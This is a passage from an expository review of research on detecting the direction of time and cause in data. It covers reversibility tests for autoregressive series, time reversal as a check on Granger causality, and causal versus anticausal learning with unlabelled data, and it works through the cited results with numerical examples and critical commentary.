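Bauer and colleagues extended the theorem to several series at once, where each value may depend on earlier values of every series. The coefficients φ then become matrices. For a model with one time lag and an invertible coefficient matrix, the process is reversible in form only if all the noise is Gaussian. Under a weaker condition on the matrix, reversibility still requires at least some components of the noise to be Gaussian. Models with more lags reduce to this case, because one can stack the recent values and noise terms into a single longer vector.

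In their simulations of five series at a time, the method found the direction even when only one noise component was non-Gaussian, which the theorem does not guarantee. They also proved that a version of the algorithm converges on the right answer as the series gets longer. Nobody had shown this before, even for single series. The result is not obvious because the algorithm tests estimated residuals rather than the true noise.

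The economic data were the quarterly growth rates of the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States from 1980 to 2011. The method could not determine the direction of time from any one country's data, but it found the right direction when it used all three together. Comparing the raw strength of dependence instead of p-values forces a choice more often. This comparison gave the right direction for the joint series and the United Kingdom, but the wrong one for Canada and the United States. The joint result illustrates how several series together can contain a signal that each lacks alone, but one correct binary answer is weak evidence because guessing would be right half the time.

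Bauer and colleagues also tested the method on daily returns of 50 NASDAQ stocks, in groups of 3, 5, 10 and 50. It never returned a time direction. They consider this a strength, because a linear model evidently does not fit these data and a wrong answer would have been worse.

In 2014, Pickup and colleagues used a similar algorithm to tell whether video clips were running forwards or backwards. They tracked moving points, modelled their velocities with two time lags, and tested whether the residuals were independent of the velocities. The theorem available at the time covered only single series, and Bauer and colleagues later supplied the justification for this use. Bauer and colleagues say the approach worked well on clips where motion was roughly linear and the noise non-Gaussian. Pickup and colleagues also tried a classifier trained on example clips, and a rule based on the fact that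 one motion often splits into several (as when a ball breaks up a group of others) but several rarely merge into one.

### Reversal as a check on Granger causality

Time reversal also has a use when the order is known. A series x *Granger-causes* a series y if the past of x improves predictions of y beyond what the past of y already allows. The usual score is

F(x→y) = log(error variance using the past of y ÷ error variance using the past of both).

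The net score is F(x→y) − F(y→x). A positive value suggests that x drives y.

Measurement noise can produce such a score when neither series affects the other. If two sensors record the same signal and each adds its own noise, each helps predict the other, because two noisy readings of the signal's past predict it better than one. EEG electrodes are a typical case. Haufe and colleagues therefore proposed computing the scores again on the reversed series. If x drives y, the net score from x to y should be lower there than on the original series.

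The check removes false results that come from mixtures. These scores depend only on the covariances between the series at different time lags. If both series are mixtures of the same independent signals, the covariance of x now with y later equals that of y now with x later. Reversing time then leaves the covariances and the scores unchanged, so the net score does not fall.

It was less clear whether the check gives the right answer when one series really influences the other. Winkler, Panknin and colleagues (2015), in *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality*, proved that it does for two series that follow a linear autoregressive model, if x influences y but not the reverse and the residuals of the two series are uncorrelated. Under these conditions, reversing the series strictly lowers the net score.

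For example, suppose x is a series of independent values with variance 1, and y(t) = x(t−1) + n(t), where n is independent noise with variance 1.

| | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance for x, from x alone | 1 | 1 |
| Error variance for x, from both series | 1 | 1/2 |
| Error variance for y, from y alone | 2 | 2 |
| Error variance for y, from both series | 1 | 2 |
| F(x→y) | log 2 | 0 |
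| F(y→x) | 0 | log 2 |

In reversed order, y comes before the value of x that produced it, so y helps to predict x. The general proof has the same two parts. First, reversal cannot make x harder to predict, because y may now contain information about x. Second, Winkler and colleagues show that the determinant of the residuals' covariance matrix is the same in both directions. In the example, this determinant is the product of the two error variances, which is 1 × 1 forward and 1/2 × 2 in reverse, so when one variance falls the other must rise.

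The net score changes sign here, but it does not always. A stricter version of the check that requires a sign change therefore misses some real influences. In simulations with 2,000 time points, the version that requires only that the score fall detected real influences about as often as the ordinary net score and almost never responded to mixed noise. It still gave false results when a hidden third series drove the other two.

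If x and n are Gaussian, the example also shows how the two senses of reversibility differ. The reversed pair follows an ordinary linear model with independent noise, in which y drives x, so the pair is reversible in form but not in distribution. Someone who did not know the direction of the recording could not tell whether it runs forward and x drives y, or backward and y drives x.

### Irreversibility as a distance between distributions

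A different kind of measure, based on reversibility in distribution, compares the probabilities of short sequences with those of the same sequences in reverse, for example using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and in some physical models it equals the entropy that the system produces.

Such a divergence measures how much the two directions differ but can't identify the true one, because reversing a recording only swaps the two distributions and leaves the divergence unchanged. Identifying the true direction requires a further assumption, such as linear dynamics with independent noise.

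Estimating the divergence is also impractical for long sequences, because the number of possible sequences grows too fast with length. Researchers have therefore proposed many simpler statistics. Dalle Nogare and Fulcher (2025), in *Identifying statistical indicators of temporal asymmetry using a data-driven approach*, compared 6,082 of them on 35 simulated systems, 15 reversible in distribution and 20 not. They generated 100 series of 5,000 values from each system. For every statistic, they computed the absolute difference between its values on each series and on the same series reversed. They then gave each series the label, reversible or irreversible, of the series from another system with the most similar difference.

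Reversing a series cannot change 1,414 of these statistics, including the mean and the ordinary autocorrelation, which averages the product of values a fixed distance apart. Most of the rest were about as accurate as guessing, but 127 exceeded 72% accuracy, and the best reached about 89%. The average of x(t) times the cube of x(t+1) reached 85%, and the frequency of two rises in a row reached 73%. A widely used measure, the average cubed change from one value to a later one, stayed below 71%. For comparison, calling every series irreversible would be right 57% of the time.

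No statistic worked on every system. The cubed statistic detected the irreversibility of an autoregressive series with uniform noise but missed that of the logistic map, a standard chaotic system. The frequency of double rises did the opposite. For each irreversible system, at least one statistic gave the correct answer on at least 99% of the series, but someone with a new recording would not know which one to use. A low value of any single statistic is therefore poor evidence that a process is reversible.

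Dalle Nogare and Fulcher also compared how accurately models forecast series forwards and backwards. A flexible nonlinear model predicted irreversible systems more accurately forwards. Simple linear models sometimes predicted the reversed series better, perhaps because reversal made the data fit the models' assumptions. The halving series is easier to predict backwards, but they quote an earlier remark that such systems "must be rare".

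### Screening series before forecasting

In *Retrodictive Forecasting*, Damour (2026) proposed using a time series' irreversibility to decide how to forecast it. The method trains a network to reconstruct the past from the future. To make a forecast, it searches for the plausible future from which the network best reconstructs the observed past. Damour expected this to help only for irreversible series, so the method first tests for irreversibility. The test estimates the divergence between forward and reversed windows at three lengths, for both the values and their changes, and compares it with the divergence after randomly shuffling windows between the two sets.

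The screen classified all six test series as Damour had predicted, but the forecasting results are less favourable. The table gives the root mean squared error for 16 future values, in standardised units, with the lowest error in each row in bold.

| Series | Passed screen | Mean of training data | Simple forward network | Generative forward network | Backward method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear autoregression | Yes | **1.030** | 1.156 | 1.048 | 1.038 |
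| Random jumps with decay | Yes | 0.883 | 0.772 | **0.749** | 0.782 |
| North Sea wind | Yes | 1.384 | 1.034 | **0.931** | 1.025 |
| North Sea sunlight | Yes | 0.963 | 0.195 | 0.168 | **0.160** |
| Random walk | No | 1.728 | **0.066** | 0.087 | 0.124 |
| Noisy sine wave | No | 1.001 | 0.622 | 0.616 | **0.612** |

Damour counts the backward method as successful on a series that passed the screen if its error is at most 5% above that of the simple forward network. All four series met this criterion, and on sunlight the error was 17.7% lower. But the generative forward network is a closer comparison, because its design is similar and differs mainly in direction. Compared with that network, the backward method has about 5% lower error on sunlight and higher error on two of the other three series. On the remaining one, the nonlinear autoregression, its error is lower than that of both networks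 but not lower than that of the plain average of the training data.

The backward method was best on one of the four series that passed and one of the two that failed. The size of the divergence did not predict the gain either. The divergence was by far the largest for the random jumps, where Damour attributes the poor result to a search that often gets stuck. Six series are too few to rule out irreversibility as a useful screen, but these results do not show that it identifies which series to forecast backwards.

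### Drivers and changed conditions

Knowing the direction of time does not settle which variable drives which. The growth rates of the three countries had a detectable time order, but this gives no reason to think that American growth affects Canadian growth rather than the reverse. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2012) needed a separate model for that question. In *Causal Inference on Time Series using Structural Equation Models*, they model each series as a function of its direct causes, past or present, and of noise that is independent across the series. They proved that the causal graph is identifiable under suitable restrictions on the functions.

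One of their results is that the causal graph of linear Gaussian series is identifiable if each series depends on its own past, there are no feedback loops between series, and no influences happen to cancel out. This result relies on knowing the order of time. Yet by Bauer and colleagues' theorem, the direction of time in such series can't be detected from a linear model's residuals. It can therefore be possible to identify which series influence which even when the direction of time can't be detected, and the reverse also occurs.

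Hidden common causes are also a problem for forecasters. Falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and later brings a storm. The reading comes before the storm and helps to predict it, so the barometer Granger-causes the storm. A forecaster trained on these readings uses only the past to predict the future, and a test of time direction might correctly find the order of the recordings. If someone then moves the barometer into a pressurised room, the forecasts fail, although storms form as before.

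Predicting forward in time is also not always more robust to change than predicting backward. Suppose that in the halving series e now equals 1/2 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. The old forward rule, X(t−1)/2 + 1/4, still has a mean squared error of 0.0625, but its predictions are now too low by 0.2 on average. Changing the rule to X(t−1)/2 + 0.45 would reduce the mean squared error to 0.0225. The backward rule needs no adjustment, because removing the first digit recovers the previous value whatever the odds.

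## Predicting effects from causes and causes from effects

The forward rule for the halving series predicts an effect from its cause, and the backward rule predicts a cause from its effect. Other prediction tasks also have a direction in this sense, even when they don't involve time. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues argued in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) that this direction determines which kinds of extra data can help a learner and which parts of a model to keep when the distribution shifts.

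In *causal learning*, the input x is the cause and the target y is the effect. An example is predicting from a DNA sequence how a cell will splice (cut and rejoin) the RNA copied from it. In *anticausal learning*, the input is the effect and the target is the cause, as when a program infers from an image which digit a writer meant to draw.

### What the direction implies

In *semi-supervised learning*, a learner has a few inputs labelled with their targets and many more without labels. The unlabelled inputs improve its estimate of P(x). They can improve its estimate of P(y | x), which it needs to predict y, only if P(x) contains information about P(y | x). By the ICM principle, P(x) contains no such information in causal learning, where x is the cause. For example, thousands more DNA sequences would show which sequences are common, but not how cells splice them. In anticausal learning, x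 is the effect, so P(x) and P(y | x) may share information.

Suppose a disease raises a blood reading from around 1 to around 3. Readings from thousands of undiagnosed people form two clusters, and a few diagnoses are enough to show which cluster contains the ill people. Now suppose people take a drug in doses of around 1 or around 3 grams, and a program has to predict who recovers. The doses form the same two clusters, but the dose needed for recovery could be 0.5, 2 or 5 grams. More data on doses alone would not narrow this down.

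Semi-supervised methods usually assume some link between P(x) and P(y | x), for example that inputs in the same cluster have the same target. One theorem about learning from unlabelled data assumes instead that the features are conditionally independent given the label. Schölkopf and colleagues remark in their 2021 review that one would expect this if the label causes the features.

The direction also matters when the distribution changes and nobody has labelled examples from the new one.

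| What is available | Causal learning | Anticausal learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs from a new distribution | Keep the distribution of targets given inputs (covariate shift) | Find out whether P(y) or the mechanism changed |
| Targets from a new distribution | Find out whether P(x) or the mechanism changed | Keep the distribution of inputs given targets and recalculate the prediction rule (label shift) |

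The two countries from the first table of cities show how the recalculation works. In Country 1, a cold city is high with probability 0.8. Suppose someone has only temperatures from Country 2, where 32% of cities are cold. If altitude affects temperature in the same way in both countries, the share h of high cities in Country 2 satisfies

0.8h + 0.2(1 − h) = 0.32,

so h = 0.2. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability that a cold city is high, 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.32 = 0.5, without a single altitude from Country 2. The method fails if high and low cities are cold equally often, because the equation then has no unique solution. It also gives a wrong answer if the physics differs between the countries rather than the share of high cities. Schölkopf and colleagues sketch ways to tell these two kinds of change apart, but they call them rough ideas.

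In causal learning, the fitted model may need to change even if P(y | x) stays the same. With limited data, training favours simple functions that fit well where the training inputs were common, and the new inputs may lie elsewhere.

### A proof for one simple case

The 2012 argument leaves open how much information P(x) contains about P(y | x) in anticausal learning. *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2015) answers this for a noiseless relation y = f(x), where f is increasing and both variables range from 0 to 1. The learner receives points one at a time and guesses y for each new x. Without unlabelled data, it draws straight lines between the points it already has.

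They express the independence of cause and mechanism as zero correlation between the density of the cause and the slope of the function from cause to effect. They prove that knowing P(x) lowers the learner's total error if and only if the density of x is correlated with the slope of f, the function from x to the variable being predicted. Their error measure penalises misses more when labelled points are close. The independence assumption makes this correlation zero when x is the cause, but positive when x is the effect and the relation is not a straight line.

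For example, let the cause c be uniform between 0 and 1 and the effect be e = c². Half the effects are below 0.25, because half the causes are below 0.5. Someone with a long list of effects who knows that the cause is uniform can infer that e = 0.25 corresponds to c = 0.5, and can recover the rest of the inverse function in the same way, without labelled pairs. A list of causes alone would not help recover the function, because it would look uniform whatever the function was.

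Janzing and Schölkopf deliberately gave both variables the same range. They warn that in most semi-supervised tasks the input has many dimensions while the target is one of a few labels, and that people could mistake the effects of this difference for effects of causal direction. Most of the empirical evidence could be misread in this way.

### The test on published results

Schölkopf and colleagues tested their prediction on results from three earlier studies. They sorted the data sets into three groups, and describe the sorting as subjective:

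- *Anticausal or confounded*: at least one feature is an effect of the target or shares a hidden cause with it.
- *Causal*: some features cause the target, and none is an effect of it or shares a cause with it. In practice they also accepted data sets where they thought the dependence was mainly causal.
- *Unclear*: the documentation or their own knowledge was insufficient.

| Results they reanalysed | Causal data sets | Gain on causal data sets | Gain on anticausal or confounded data sets |
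|---|---|---|---|
| 8 classification data sets, 11 semi-supervised methods | 1 | Not significant | On most |
| 26 classification data sets, self-training | 3 | Not significant | On several |
| 31 regression data sets, one method | 9 | Usually little | On all 7 |

In self-training, a model labels the unlabelled examples itself and then trains on them. The first comparison is the least reliable because its methods had access to the test inputs during training, and most were not extensions of the baseline classifiers.

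For regression, the p-value for an effect of unlabelled data was 0.0156 on the anticausal data sets and 0.65 on the causal ones. With seven data sets, 0.0156 is the lowest value this test can give, and it occurs whenever all seven improve. The hypothesis predicts a difference between the two groups, but Schölkopf and colleagues do not report a test for one. The groups also differ in subject. Six of the seven anticausal data sets are medical, while the causal ones include car fuel consumption, computer performance and house prices. Schölkopf and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, which is appropriate given that it has only 13 causal data sets in total.

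### Data sets of text

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to language in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, inferring the causal direction from how people collected the data. If a translator reads an English sentence and writes a Spanish one, the English sentence is the cause, because changing it would change the translation but not vice versa. A program that translates English into Spanish learns causally from such pairs, and anticausally from pairs where the Spanish came first. Developers usually mix the two kinds of pairs.

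| Task | What came first | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising an article | The article | Causal |
| Marking a sentence's grammatical structure | The sentence | Causal |
| Inferring a reviewer's sentiment from a review | The sentiment | Anticausal |
| Answering questions that annotators wrote about a given passage | The answer | Anticausal |
| Answering questions that people typed into a search engine | The question | Causal |

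Since the ICM principle was meant for physical processes, they first checked whether it holds for translations. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a description length they could compute. They trained a model on a small part of the data, counted the bits it needed to encode the next part, and repeated this with growing parts. If the principle holds, encoding the original text first and then the translation given the original should take fewer bits than the opposite order.

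| Original → translation | Sentence pairs | Original first (kilobits) | Translation first (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Spanish | 81,000 | 2,080 | 2,427 |
| Spanish → English | 81,000 | 3,403 | 3,590 |
| English → French | 16,000 | 524 | 590 |
| French → English | 16,000 | 759 | 703 |
| Spanish → French | 15,000 | 759 | 811 |
| French → Spanish | 15,000 | 721 | 761 |

Five of the six results match the prediction; at least five would match by chance about one time in nine. For English and French, the order starting with English was shorter whichever language was the original, so this pair gives no evidence of direction. In the other two pairs, the shorter order changed with the original.

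Jin and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they controlled which text was the cause and which was the effect. They shifted each letter of English sentences 13 places along the alphabet, a cipher that is its own inverse, and added noise to the version chosen as the effect. Unlabelled data raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with the correct text on a scale from 0 to 100, by 2 to 4 points for predicting the effect and by 38 points for predicting the cause. Part of the larger gain may come from the training method, because the network learned from unlabelled text by removing noise from it, and predicting the cause also required removing noise.

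They then surveyed published results:

| Technique | Mean gain, causal tasks | Mean gain, anticausal tasks | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised learning | 0.04 ± 4.23 (55 results) | 1.70 ± 2.05 (50 results) | 0.011 |
| Domain adaptation | 5.18 ± 6.57 (22 results) | 1.26 ± 1.79 (11 results) | 0.023 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations. The average gain of 0.04 fits the argument's prediction, but the spread is large. Losses on causal tasks are compatible with the argument, because a method that assumes a link between P(x) and P(y | x) can do harm when no such link exists. But the average is near zero, so gains must have offset the losses, and the argument doesn't explain those gains.

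In domain adaptation, developers take a model trained on plenty of data from one source and adjust it with a few labelled examples from another. Jin and colleagues expected larger gains for causal tasks because the mechanism should be the same in both sources. But one could also argue that a shared mechanism should make the gains smaller, because the original model should already do well on the new source. The second survey therefore supports the principle less strongly than one would judge from its p-value.

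In both surveys, the causal tasks often require long or structured outputs, such as summaries, while the anticausal tasks often require choosing among a few labels. Jin and colleagues also warn that selective publication and researchers' uneven interest in different tasks may have exaggerated the differences.

### Tasks that are hard to classify

Whether a prediction is causal or anticausal can depend on details that the data don't show. A reviewer's opinion causes the text of the review, so inferring the opinion from the text is anticausal. If a website pays someone else to read the review and rate it, the text causes the rating, so predicting the rating from the text is causal. The texts and even the ratings could be identical in both cases.

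The causal direction is even harder to decide for photographs. Annotators see a picture of a cat and write "cat", so the image causes the label. But the cat was there before the picture, so the full causal chain is animal → photograph → label, and a classifier is supposed to recognise the cat, not imitate the annotator. Annotators learned to recognise cats by seeing many of them, so their labelling fits what photographs look like, much as the fly's neuron fits its stimuli. Unlabelled photographs could therefore help train the classifier even though the image causes the label.

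Because both readings are defensible, someone who already knows that unlabelled data help with a task could be tempted to call it anticausal. Tasks should therefore be classified as causal or anticausal before the analysis, as the regression data were in 2012.

Many tasks also have both causes and effects of the target among their inputs. Doctors predict a disease from risk factors, such as age and smoking, and from symptoms. von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, worked out what unlabelled patients can contribute in this case. With c for the causes and e for the effects, the joint distribution is

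P(c) P(y | c) P(e | c, y).

The prediction P(y | c, e) depends only on the last two factors, so by the ICM principle P(c) does not improve it. The useful information is in P(e | c), which describes how symptoms vary among people with the same risk factors.

Suppose c is near −4 or 4, and e is about 0.5c in healthy people and −0.5c in ill people. The points (4, 2) and (−4, −2) are far apart, but both belong to healthy people. A method that groups nearby points would separate people by c and be wrong about half the time. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proposed *conditional self-learning*, which fits one line for each class and assigns each unlabelled point to the class whose line better predicts its e.

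They tested it on two medical data sets, with 20 labelled and 200 unlabelled patients in each run:

| Method | Accuracy, diabetes | Accuracy, heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, labelled data only | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Causal model, labelled data only | 66.9% | 55.0% |
| Same causal model with unlabelled data | 69.5% | 51.8% |
| Conditional self-learning | 65.9% | 71.9% |
| Standard semi-supervised method (linear) | 60.2% | 74.6% |

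Conditional self-learning did better than logistic regression on the diabetes and heart disease datasets. But on diabetes, the causal model did slightly better without any unlabelled data, and on heart disease, a method that ignores causal structure had the highest accuracy. Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025) have since extended the approach to other causal graphs in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*. They use labelled and unlabelled data to train a model that generates additional labelled examples.

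### When extra inputs do help causal learning

Some theorems guarantee that unlabelled data improve certain methods whatever the causal direction, which seems to contradict the claim that such data are useless in causal learning. Von Kügelgen and colleagues reply that the claim is about estimating P(y | x) at each x. Researchers usually measure the average loss over all inputs, and P(x) determines how much each input counts in that average, so unlabelled data can still help reduce it.

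The input distribution affects which model is best when the model class is fixed and does not contain the true function. Suppose x causes y, y = x² exactly, and x is always 1 or 2. The model must have the form y = bx, so it cannot fit both points. If the two inputs are equally common, the best slope is 1.8. If 90% of inputs are 1, the best slope is about 1.31, and using it instead of 1.8 reduces the mean squared error from 0.59 to 0.28. Unlabelled inputs help in choosing the slope because they show how common each input is, though they contain no information about the function. They would be unnecessary if the model could represent x².

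Data on causes alone can also lower a predictor's worst-case loss. Suppose exactly one of four chemicals causes a rash, nobody knows which, and a predictor has to name one. If it names the wrong one, it makes mistakes about everyone exposed to either that chemical or the true cause. If 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people are exposed to the four chemicals, with no overlap, naming the most common one risks errors on up to 70% of people, while naming the rarest risks errors on up to 50%. The exposure data therefore improve the choice, even though they don't show which chemical is more likely to cause the rash.

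The reply is sound, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because benchmarks report average losses. A gain on a causal data set could come from a poorly fitting model rather than a failure of the ICM principle. The lack of a gain on an anticausal data set doesn't refute the hypothesis either, since the argument is only that unlabelled data may help. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite a 2008 proof that the cluster assumption can make results worse even when each of two classes has a simple Gaussian distribution.

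### Generalising beyond the training data

In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) asked how well models work on inputs unlike any in their training data. A mechanism applies to every input. If natural mechanisms are continuous and learning can come close to identifying them, as they assume, a model trained in the causal direction might also work on new kinds of input.

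Kilbertus and colleagues see no such reason for optimism in the anticausal direction, because a simple function can have a complicated inverse. Multiplying two large primes takes far less work than recovering them from their product. In many physical problems, a tiny error in measuring an effect leads to a huge error in the inferred cause. They think this may be why small changes to an image can fool accurate classifiers. Almost all such attacks they knew of were on anticausal tasks, but most researchers had looked for them in image classification, which is anticausal.

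Their remedy is a search in which a program proposes possible causes, runs each through a causal model, and stops when one reproduces the observed effect. To recognise a cat, it would render three-dimensional objects from many angles until an image matched the photograph. The program can use an ordinary anticausal network to choose which causes to try first. Physicists do something similar when they simulate hundreds of thousands of pairs of black holes to find the masses and spins that match a gravitational wave.

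Kilbertus and colleagues prove that the search works if the causal model is known and noiseless and there are finitely many possible causes. They add that it cannot be fooled, which is true only if causes with different labels never have the same effect. This condition can fail, since a photograph of a lifelike statue of a cat could match a photograph of a cat. Kilbertus and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the projects they cite as evidence differ from ordinary classifiers in many ways besides using a causal model.

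They also accept that some inverses are easy. The backward rule for the halving series is one.

### Merging predictors

Causal direction can also matter when combining models that use different inputs, such as one hospital's model based on a risk factor and another's based on a symptom. Garrido Mejia, Blöbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Causal vs. Anticausal merging of predictors*, studied this for a target Y that is −1 or 1 and two continuous inputs, X₁ and X₂. Many joint models agree with what is known about each input, so the researchers select one by *causal maximum entropy*. This method chooses the most spread-out distribution of the causes that matches the known averages, then does the same for the effects given the causes.

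The result is logistic regression if X₁ and X₂ cause Y, and linear discriminant analysis if Y causes them. Linear discriminant analysis models each class as a Gaussian distribution. When all means, variances and covariances are known, the two methods give parallel boundaries between the classes, so the causal assumption hardly matters.

The causal direction matters when a covariance is missing. Suppose both values of Y are equally likely, both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariances with Y are 0.6 and 0.3, but nobody has measured X₁ and X₂ together. If the inputs cause Y, the method assumes that they are uncorrelated, and X₁ gets twice the weight of X₂. If Y causes the inputs, the method assumes that they are independent given Y. Their covariance is then 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, because Y affects both, and X₁ gets about 2.8 times the weight of X₂.

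Now suppose that the missing number is the covariance of X₂ with Y. The causal model ignores X₂, but Garrido Mejia and colleagues argue that an anticausal model can still use it. If Y is the only reason that the inputs are correlated, and their covariance is 0.18, then the missing number is 0.18 / 0.6 = 0.3. The covariance of the inputs can come from unlabelled data, so this is another case where unlabelled data are informative only in the anticausal direction. The results are mathematical, with one illustration on synthetic data, and don't show how often the choice of direction matters in practice.

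### What a gain from unlabelled data identifies

Jin and colleagues suggest using these patterns to discover causal direction. If unlabelled data help more when predicting A from B than when predicting B from A, then A is probably the cause in the process that produced the data. In their cipher experiment, the same network design gained 38 points in one direction and only a few in the other, so the difference came from the task.

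The gain is the difference in accuracy between a training run with the extra inputs and one without, and it doesn't measure what either network computes. For example, unlabelled skin-cancer photographs might well cluster by whether they show surgical ink, and self-training on them could raise accuracy on held-out photographs by making the network rely more on ink. The gain would correctly suggest that the task is anticausal or confounded, but the network would have become less useful for patients whose lesions no doctor had marked yet.

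## Experiments that compare how fast each direction is learned

Researchers have also tried to infer causal direction from how fast models learn. Suppose two models fit the same data equally well, one factorized in the causal direction and the other in the reverse. If the data distribution then shifts, the causal model may need fewer new examples to adapt. A more recent proposal requires no shift and compares only how fast a network learns each direction.

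### One part to relearn

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, studied a cause A and an effect B that each take N values. The causal model stores P(A) and P(B | A) as tables, and the anticausal model stores P(B) and P(A | B). The two models fit equally well when trained on the same large data set. The researchers then changed P(A) but not P(B | A), and updated both models after each new example.

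A distribution over N values has N − 1 free parameters, because the probabilities add up to 1. A conditional table contains N such distributions.

| | Causal model | Anticausal model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the marginal distribution | N − 1 | N − 1 |
| Parameters in the conditional table | N(N − 1) | N(N − 1) |
| Parameters to relearn after a change in P(A) | N − 1 | N² − 1 |
| The same for N = 10 | 9 | 99 |

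Bengio and colleagues prove that if a model has learned a mechanism correctly and the shift doesn't change that mechanism, the expected gradient for its parameters is zero. Single examples still change these parameters, but the changes cancel on average. Models with more parameters to adjust tend to need more examples, so they expected the causal model, which has fewer to adjust after the shift, to adapt faster.

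In 10,000 simulated shifts with N = 10, the causal model's lead was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough data, both models performed equally well.

They turned this lead into a method for finding the direction. Let L(A→B) be the product of the probabilities that the causal model gives to the new examples while it adapts, and L(B→A) the same for the anticausal model. A number σ(γ) between 0 and 1 is the weight on "A causes B". The method minimises

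R = −log[σ(γ) L(A→B) + (1 − σ(γ)) L(B→A)].

The gradient of R with respect to γ is σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), where Δ = log L(A→B) − log L(B→A). If the causal model gives a batch of new examples a higher likelihood than the other model does, Δ is positive and a gradient step raises the weight on "A causes B". In the simulations, the weight rose from 0.5 to 1 within 500 batches, each from a new distribution. A version of the method also worked when the learner received only rotated mixtures of A and B and had to find the angle that undid the rotation.

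The weight converges to whichever model has the higher average log-likelihood during adaptation, so the method finds the causal direction only if the causal model adapts faster. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the causal model's advantage would be smaller if P(B | A) changed instead of P(A).

### How far the parameters have to move

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, object that counting parameters is not enough, because the usual error bounds for stochastic gradient descent do not depend on their number. After T examples, the expected error is at most

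(δ/c + cB²) / (2√T),

where c sets the step size, B limits the size of the gradients, and δ is the squared distance between the starting parameters and the best parameters for the new distribution. Only δ differs much between the two models. The formula is an upper bound, so they checked it in simulations and found that models with a smaller δ did tend to have a lower error after 100 examples.

Their parameters are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant. For variables with two values, δ is half the sum of the squared changes in log-odds, so it is easy to compute for the table of cities. Each row below starts from Country 1, where half the cities are high, and 80% of the high cities and 20% of the low cities are cold.

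| Change | δ, causal model | δ, anticausal model |
|---|---|---|
| The share of high cities falls from 50% to 20% | 0.96 | 2.21 |
| Heating leaves 10% of cities cold, whatever their altitude | 6.75 | 4.34 |
| Heating leaves 50% of high cities cold; low cities are unaffected | 0.96 | 0.72 |

In the first row, the log-odds that a city is high fall by log 4. By Bayes' rule, they fall by the same amount among both cold and warm cities, so the anticausal model has to make this change twice and also adjust its share of cold cities. Le Priol and colleagues prove that with N values, a change in the cause's distribution always makes the anticausal model's δ at least N times as large as the causal model's.

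The second row reverses the result. The causal model stores a separate temperature distribution for each altitude and must move all of them to the same new values, while the anticausal model stores the overall share of cold cities only once. Changes of this type make the effect independent of the cause. For such changes, the causal model is closer only if the effect's new distribution lies within a certain radius of a point that depends on the old distribution. In this example the radius is zero, so the anticausal model is closer for every new share of cold cities except 50%, where the two are equal.

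The third row is the strongest evidence against the parameter-count argument. Only one of the causal model's three numbers changes, which is as sparse as a mechanism shift can be. All three of the anticausal model's numbers change, yet its parameters have a shorter distance to move. For larger tables, Le Priol and colleagues derive that the two distances are on a similar scale when a single row of P(B | A) changes.

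The simulations used 20 values per variable and drew the original distributions in two ways. The "dense" method makes every distribution equally likely. With the "sparse" method, each value of the cause usually leads to only a few values of the effect.

| What changes | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| The cause's distribution | Causal model much faster | Causal model slightly faster |
| The effect's mechanism | Anticausal model faster | No consistent difference |
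| Average over five changes of each kind | Causal model faster | No consistent difference |

Bengio and colleagues used the dense kind, which reveals the direction even without a shift. P(B) is an average over many random rows of P(B | A), so it is usually more even than P(A). With 10 values per variable, always choosing the variable with the more even distribution as the effect is wrong in about one case in a thousand. The sparse kind removes this clue, and the causal model loses most of its lead. Rising variances similarly revealed the causal order in simulated linear systems.

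The two models can also adapt equally fast. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) adds a sensitive attribute, such as sex, whose distribution both models represent in the same form. If only that distribution changes, both models start equally far from the parameters that fit the new data.

Adaptation speed therefore indicates causal direction only if we know what kind of change occurred. If the A → B model adapts faster, it may be that A causes B and the distribution of A changed, or that B causes A and the mechanism that produces A from B changed.

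### Graphs with more variables

*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to simulated graphs of 10 and 20 variables. Each model had one small network per variable, which predicted that variable from others in the same row. The models differed mainly in which inputs these networks could use: only the variable's causes, only its effects, both, or all other variables.

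Models with restricted inputs adapted considerably faster than models that used all inputs. But the model that used only causes was just slightly faster than the other restricted models, so most of the gain came from having fewer inputs rather than from their being causal.

Before any adaptation, the model that used both causes and effects had the best average predictions, as expected when most mechanisms are unchanged. But when the experimenters set a variable at random, its value no longer carried information about its causes, so models that still used it to predict those causes could fail badly. The causes-only model avoided this problem but did worse on variables without causes, for which it had no inputs.

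Scherrer and colleagues also measured which networks changed during adaptation. In the model with unrestricted inputs, most of them changed substantially. In the causal model, the changes were concentrated in the network for the variable that the experimenters had altered, even though every network was free to change. This result comes close to "captured causal structure" in the sense that internal parts match mechanisms. But the experimenters had built in one part per variable, whereas a single large network starts with no such parts. They had also either supplied the graph or trained the model to find it from experimental data.

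### Comparing losses instead of speeds

Measuring adaptation takes many training runs. Li, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations*, skip it. They train one model to predict B from A and another to predict A from B, then measure both losses on the new data without further training. Their score is

S = (rise in loss for predicting A from B) − (rise in loss for predicting B from A),

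and a positive S means that A causes B. The reasoning is that P(B | A) has not changed, so the model that uses it should do about as well as before.

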